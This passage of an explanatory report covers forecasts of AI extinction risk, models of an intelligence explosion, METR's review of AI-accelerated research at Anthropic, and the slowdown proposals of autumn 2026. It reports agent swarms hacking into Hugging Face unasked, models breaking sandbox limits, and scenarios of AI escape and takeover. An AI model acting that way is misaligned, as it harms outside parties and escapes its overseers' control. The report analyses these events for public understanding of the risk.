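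Part of the explanation may be who took part. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Former participants also complained about the format. They exchanged written comments with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates, and some waited more than a week for a reply.

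One superforecaster guessed that about half of the superforecasters' dispute with AI experts was about how powerful AI would become this century. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap.

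Much of the rest concerned what a hostile AI could do. Participants with low estimates argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, since many live in remote places and would pose no threat to an AI. This is a good reason for a low extinction estimate but a weaker reason to feel safe, because an AI could take permanent control of the world and leave those people alone. AI Impacts counted such an outcome in its extinction questions, so its figures are hard to compare with the tournament's.

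### A panel that separates slow progress from fast

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

In May and June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The forecasters did this for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

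| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it gives governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act. The experts' answers support the pessimists' claim that speed matters, but the experts still gave a 90 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century in the rapid-progress scenario.

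Combining the two columns into a single risk requires a probability of rapid progress. Forecasters had instead estimated what *share of the panel* would say in 2030 that the rapid description fitted best. The institute's first report gave the result as 23 percent for the rapid world by 2030, which read like a probability. But if every forecaster were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid description, most of the panel would choose another one, and nobody would have given a probability for rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

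The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in a later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, conducted in April and May 2026, by asking for the chance that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert said 80 percent, and expected AGI around 2050 if it happened. Of the experts, 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8 percent of superforecasters, compared with 42 percent of the public.

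That summer the panel forecast the benefits of rapid AI progress. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include a 10-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine currently cannot eradicate. The rise in life expectancy is large, but it would still leave people living far short of the 150 years that Amodei describes.

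### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys can show how many people hold a view, but little about why. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

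Twenty of the researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six warned that whoever automated research first could gain too much power.

People can hold these views without expecting an explosion. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 interviews researchers doubted explosive growth because of technical limits, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen researchers distinguished running experiments from having good ideas, and often thought coming up with ideas would be harder to automate. One PhD student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize which ideas will matter.

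Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from present systems to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the participants from leading companies said they regularly discussed such scenarios at work. One academic said that raising them in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Company researchers attributed the split to having seen progress up close and watched earlier objections fail, and also said that strong believers in rapid progress often leave academia to join the companies. More skeptical participants said that companies have investors to impress. All these explanations are plausible, so the split is poor evidence about which side is right.

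The 20 out of 25 figure does not mean that 80 percent of AI researchers agree, because Field and colleagues did not choose people at random and recruited partly among researchers who had written about self-improvement. One author did all the interpretive coding of the transcripts, and Claude sorted some answers into categories. Field and colleagues also defined an explosion differently from AI Impacts, requiring a process that eventually continues without people.

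### How well experts have predicted AI so far

Experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey forecast an even chance of AI being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

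The tournament's participants also expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in late 2025, when their median forecast was that AI would solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant solving only five of 15 problems, so the score is a noisy measure.

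Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a more worried group whose forecasts were more accurate. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, and their median predictions of 2025 results on tests of AI research skills were mostly about right.

These results are a reason to distrust expert medians that put powerful AI decades away. They are much weaker evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous, because someone can predict the speed of progress correctly and still misjudge its consequences. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, partly because both groups were too optimistic about green technology.

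The surveys refute the common claims that only a fringe takes extinction seriously and that experts generally expect it. They cannot show whether 5 percent is correct, because there have been no intelligence explosions to check it against. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

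## Whether the feedback loop has begun, 2025 to 2026

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff speed in 2021, neither could point to a measurement of how much AI was speeding up AI research. By late 2026 there were several, but they disagreed and did not all measure the same thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI helps with research; that better AI gives better help, so gains build on one another; and that research can keep improving AI with hardly any people involved. The first is plainly true today, but it does not establish either of the others.

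### A model of an explosion in software alone

Forethought (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what might happen if a company automated all of its AI research but could not get any more chips. Progress would then depend on the software feedback loop alone. If an improvement halves the number of chips each copy of the AI needs, the company can run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. But the next one will usually be harder to find, because researchers make the easy improvements first.

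The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done on it so far. Suppose r is 1. To double the software's efficiency, the company has to double the total effort to date, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes the same amount of time. For other values of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and dividing by the doubled workforce gives

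time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

Forethought estimated that the software behind language models was doubling in efficiency about every six months while humans did the research. The table assumes that automation cuts the first doubling to four months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
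|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 58 months | 214 months |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 6 days | 14 months |

Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1, but the difference can be hard to see at first. The first three doublings take 12 months at r = 1 and 11 months at r = 1.2, so people could easily mistake the first year of a mild explosion for steady growth.

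Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The formula above gives a similar answer, 33 months at r = 1.2 and 13 months at r = 1.9.

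These estimates are uncertain and may be too high. Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, but the computing power they used was also growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from the added computing power. Past values of r may also not hold in the future, since nobody knows how many easy improvements remain.

### Why the loop might stall

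Researchers cannot tell which of their ideas work until they test them, and the tests need computers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a simple formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If labor doubles and computing power stays the same, progress rises by only 46 percent. Adding this to Forethought's model with r = 1.2 means that ten doublings of software take 113 months instead of 25. Each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the company's research output has grown only 1.46 times, so each doubling takes 1.22 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8.

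Forethought replies that better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If each doubling of software efficiency doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would double and the forecast would return to 25 months. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers need. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion in software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small tests about how a method works in a huge model, although they can already extrapolate from very small tests in some cases. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that settling the question will take more data.

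Training also takes time. A company may need three months or more to train a leading model, but in the table the tenth doubling takes about six weeks at r = 1.2 and six days at r = 1.9. A company could not keep to that schedule if it had to train a new model from scratch for every doubling. It could instead keep improving one model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to shorten the training. Nobody knows how much these methods can help.

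Some tasks may resist automation, and Amdahl's law would then limit the speedup from automating the rest. The most likely candidate is deciding what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude did well on experiments that were already specified, but that a large gap remained when it had to choose the goals. People who expect an explosion can answer that AI doesn't have to do everything at once, as long as it takes over the remaining tasks before they become bottlenecks. Modeling by Davidson and others suggests that an explosion could happen this way if automation of both software and hardware research advanced fast enough, but there is little evidence about which tasks will resist longest.

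Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Much AI research allows the same approach, because an AI can change a program, run it and check the score, but biology mostly does not. The loop might therefore run quickly on tasks with clear scores and much more slowly on most other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities without one in the "broad" capabilities that matter to the wider economy.

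### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two documents from April 2025 apply these arguments to the real world and reach very different conclusions. "AI 2027," by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. With help from its AI systems, the company's algorithms improve 50 percent faster by early 2026 than they would without AI, and three times as fast by January 2027. In September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a system that thinks about 50 times as fast as a person and is better at AI research than any human. Overall progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, because the company doesn't have enough computers for experiments.

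The story therefore includes the main bottleneck, and an intelligence explosion happens anyway. In one ending, OpenBrain races against China, keeps using a system whose goals are wrong, and nearly everyone dies by 2030. In the other, the company slows down in time to regain control, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the story as a plausible path, not the only one they expected.

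In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant. They argued that the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and people's adoption of those products each have their own speed limits. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to rebuild them and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons.

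They also doubted that more research means more progress. The number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years, but they thought researchers crowded around popular ideas and neglected unfashionable ones that later proved important. A million automated researchers who all learned from the same papers might do the same. This is a good reason not to measure an AI workforce's discoveries by its size. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because a company could tell some copies to work on unpopular ideas, and those copies would not need to worry about their careers.

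Evidence from inside an AI company tests "AI 2027" more directly than it tests "AI as Normal Technology," because Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about how fast AI methods improve and still be right that hospitals and governments would be slow to use them.

### What AI companies report about automated research

Anthropic says that AI's share of the code it approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. It also says that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI, and Google that almost all work involving code or technical design does. Chan and colleagues collected these figures, and they mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects that take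 people months by the middle of 2028. OpenAI is aiming to have an AI researcher by March of that year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A company can automate most of its coding and still do research at nearly the old speed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, and said that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. An analysis by METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, describes two possibilities that the number of lines alone cannot distinguish. If extra code is of little use unless researchers also do more of their other work, such as planning experiments, AI would have had to make coding at least 23 times faster to produce the increase, and researchers would now spend most of their time on work other than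 coding. If extra code is very useful, a much smaller gain in coding speed would have been enough.

Asking programmers how much AI helps them does not work well either. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial from spring 2025 in which METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Both results were compatible with no gain. METR thinks the real gain could be much higher, because the experiment may have missed the programmers and tasks that AI helps most. The trials also predate the models of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how reliable people's impressions are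 than of how useful AI is now.

A gain in individual productivity would not speed up AI progress by the same amount. After Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the true gain was probably about 1.55 times. He estimated that a real fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster, because research also depends on computing power.

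### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how far AI was from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any increase in staff or computing power. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number so people can compare models that took different tests. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the gains engineers reported, they estimated that each point had added about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Over ten points, a gain of 15 percent per point compounds to about four times the original productivity, and a gain of 9 percent to about 2.4 times.

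The loop was therefore not strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues thought it was getting stronger and might become self-sustaining soon. Naam had estimated that it needed to be five to ten times stronger, whereas a rise from 9 to 15 percent would make it only about two-thirds stronger. The 9 percent figure depends on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. If they overestimated it, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, the loop was further from sustaining itself than calculated.

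### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For most of this period, outsiders had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. Tests of public models had also become less informative. One of METR's best-known tests estimates the longest task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could only place the model's limit between 5 and 66 hours, according to Understanding AI.

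From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR worked with Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on headcount, computing power, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

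METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

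METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

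METR saw no strong bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as its team learned more. It still thought there was a significant risk that better models would accelerate progress further. AI was helping human researchers more than replacing them. It could not yet make major contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

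### What the study could not show

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check why METR thought there was no strong bottleneck. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This worry is reasonable if the loop is real, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment about one of the most important claims in the dispute.

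METR disclosed other problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized a company's redactions.

The 1.9 figure depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the recent improvement look bigger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

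The tests also favor work that a computer can score, such as solving a programming problem. A model could improve twice as fast on such tasks but much more slowly on work with unclear goals, which includes a good part of research. But METR thought the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world usefulness, and the newest models were nearing the maximum score on some tests.

The staff polls add little evidence. In October, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and informally, and because a company does not speed up as much as each person in it. The gain in the index was also far smaller than one would expect from a true twelvefold gain in labor.

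Anthropic's public statements had played down how close AI might be to doubling the speed of the company's research. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." From figures in the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

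### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, almost as large a jump as the one METR found at Anthropic. Epoch connects the change with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. Few people think AI had much to do with those ideas, so a doubter can reasonably ask whether another good idea explains the later jump. That objection would be stronger if METR had compared 2026 with 2023, but METR's earlier period starts in March 2024 and so already includes most of the effect of reasoning models.

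Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training, while companies also use computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them twice as many computers to test their ideas on. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor multiplies progress by 1.46 and doubling computing power multiplies it by another 1.37, which together double it. Labor therefore accounts for 55 percent of the speedup. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes about 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

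Tadepalli is inferring this from the company's incentives, and Anthropic may not have been able to expand its research computing that quickly. METR could also answer that AI still caused the speed-up if Anthropic would not have bought the extra computers without it. But the distinction matters for an explosion in software alone, which has to continue when the number of computers stays fixed. It also matters for policy, because if research computing power caused much of the speed-up, governments could slow the loop by limiting computing power, which is easier than limiting ideas.

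### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..."). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and organizational investment.

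A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, seemed to contradict this. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps to build its successors. His remark is weaker evidence than the measured trend in DeepMind's index, although DeepMind chose what the index measured and outsiders have not checked it as METR checked Anthropic's.

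Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might be doing a large and growing share of the work while only keeping progress steady. The index would then not have sped up, as DeepMind said, but it would have risen more slowly without AI, as Kavukcuoglu said. Forethought's model predicts this pattern for a loop with r near 1.

Anthropic may also have automated more of its research than DeepMind, or started from a slower rate that was easier to double. The two companies measured automation differently, so Anthropic's 26 percent of work done with only high-level supervision is not directly comparable to DeepMind's 12 percent of code changes made without human help. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together falls between the two companies' results, which is some reason to think Anthropic's acceleration was not typical of the industry.

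### Evidence that would favor each side

Speed is a poor test of whether the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Suppose each improvement leads to another half as large, and so on. The total is twice the original improvement, so the loop doubles the pace of progress, but it would die out if people stopped contributing. A company could therefore see the doubling that METR reported at Anthropic and still be well short of an explosion. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices a change in speed.

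More useful evidence would come from observing what happens when an input runs short or when a new generation of AI replaces the previous one.

| What researchers could measure | Result that would favor the doubters | Result that would favor the believers |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at a company whose research computing power stops growing | It returns toward the earlier rate. | It continues to speed up. |
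| The size of useful experiments | They have to grow along with the largest models. | Small, cheap tests predict how large models will behave. |
| Research productivity gained from each new model | Each model adds less than the one before. | Each model adds more than the one before. |
| Important advances in training methods | People still find nearly all of them. | AI finds many with little supervision. |
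| Work that no computer can score | It improves slowly while test scores soar. | It improves about as fast as test scores. |
| The pace at other companies | It stays steady, as on DeepMind's index. | It doubles, and outside reviewers confirm it. |

The companies already have much of this information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reporting, since a company could automate most of its research without outsiders noticing. Anthropic gave METR data on several of these points, including algorithmic efficiency and autonomous research by AI, but did not let METR publish the details.

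## How experts reacted in autumn 2026

At the start of 2026, many people who worked on alignment were becoming more hopeful. In January David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even with no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which reports his figures, also quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had quit his job in AI safety a month earlier because he thought existing methods would be enough. He argued that people could fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because progress from one model to the next had been extremely smooth.

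By September, people inside the AI companies were less sure that progress would stay smooth. AI was doing more of their research, and in July a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

Some commentators thought the alarm was excessive. Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compared most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes, which reveal little about the safety of the finished car. The comparison fits experiments that stay inside a laboratory better than it fits the July incident, in which the agents reached another company's servers and OpenAI did not notice until well afterward, according to a Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE.

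### Two warnings from Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives," and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that his post attracted more than 125 million views. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI did not understand what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well and were racing anyway. He suggested agreements to slow down, or even a temporary ban on making models more capable.

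Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. One outlet wrongly reported that he had resigned. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. He thought present chatbots posed little risk of extinction, but he worried about a superintelligence that came out of recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

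Hubinger meant his estimate to cover the ten years to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade," which would leave only about four years and make his estimate far more alarming.

Coxon and Hubinger know what their colleagues believe and had seen models that the public had not, so they are good witnesses to how fast AI was improving inside the companies. They have much less of an advantage in judging what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has built one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior people may be more worried because they know more, but many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they already thought AI was dangerous.

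Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that week that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. In December 2024 he had put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Because the new estimate covers a third of the time, it implies a higher annual risk, about 1 percent compared with 0.4 to 0.7 percent if the risk is the same every year.

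Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is for a civilization-scale catastrophe, which many people might survive, and it has no deadline. These figures are too different in meaning to average. They are also not independent, since Hinton was endorsing a number that Hubinger had just made famous.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still hoped for nearly everything he had described in 2024, including much faster economic growth and a renaissance of democracy. He also had personal reasons to want progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thought refusing to build AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast was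 reckless.

He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

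This forecast assumes that the agents' behavior would improve much more slowly than their abilities. Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt that, since its models broke the limits of their sandbox far less often in November than in June. But companies also tested their models before the July incident, and the tests did not prevent it.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

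1. **Evaluators inside companies.** Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and study how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements could be legally difficult.
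3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, that each side can verify.

Under the second step, a model that reached a certain ability would have to pass a safety checkpoint before its makers went further. For example, if a model could escape ordinary security measures, its makers would have to show through tests and audits that it was unlikely to break out and take control of other computers (Financial Express, 2026). For the third step, Amodei described four kinds of agreement between countries, from easiest to hardest: banning particular uses, such as making biological weapons; requiring tests before release; limiting how quickly AI improves itself; and limiting the overall pace of development. He thought the last was unlikely to happen soon, because a country that cheated could gain a great advantage.

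He had considered the pause proposed in 2023 pointless. The models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world to any significant degree, so alignment researchers would have had little to study. By 2026 the models did misbehave in interesting ways, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This argument supports slowing down now better than it justifies the earlier race, since researchers could have used those three years to prepare methods. But it does answer Yudkowsky's old worry that people would have no example of the thing they were trying to align.

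The first step resembles METR's study of Anthropic, which began a month before Amodei made his promise. His plan still lets the company remove commercially sensitive information from what evaluators publish, so readers might be unable to check the evaluators' conclusions, as happened with METR's report.

The second and third steps partly conflict. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to use tighter chip controls to keep as large a lead over China as possible, so that they have time to work on safety. But if the controls keep China behind, it has reason to suspect that a US call for a slowdown is another way to hold it back. China rejected Amodei's proposal, according to a Rest of World report listed in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

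### Replies from the industry and from Washington

Altman wrote the same day that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" and reposted his own 2023 warning. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also agreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the fears. So did President Trump, who on September 14 called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). The White House objected that a pause would let China catch up.

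Rival companies' agreement that everyone should slow down means less than it seems, because it doesn't commit any of them to slowing down until somebody can enforce it. Reuters compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do. Anthropic itself released Claude Mythos 5.2 two months after Amodei's essay. His plan allows this, since he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

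David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, suggested that the leading companies might be seeking "regulatory capture," meaning rules that burden their smaller competitors more than themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can more easily pay for audits. But AI-related shares fell after the calls for a slowdown, while both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive who only wanted to raise his company's value would have chosen a better time. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Coxon's decision to give up his job. Even if every executive had a selfish motive, that would not show whether the danger was real.

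On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026). In October Trump met the heads of the AI companies, who made a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." A Fortune headline listed by Shapira described this as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

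Trump became less dismissive but still did not favor regulation. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

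### The warning of September 28

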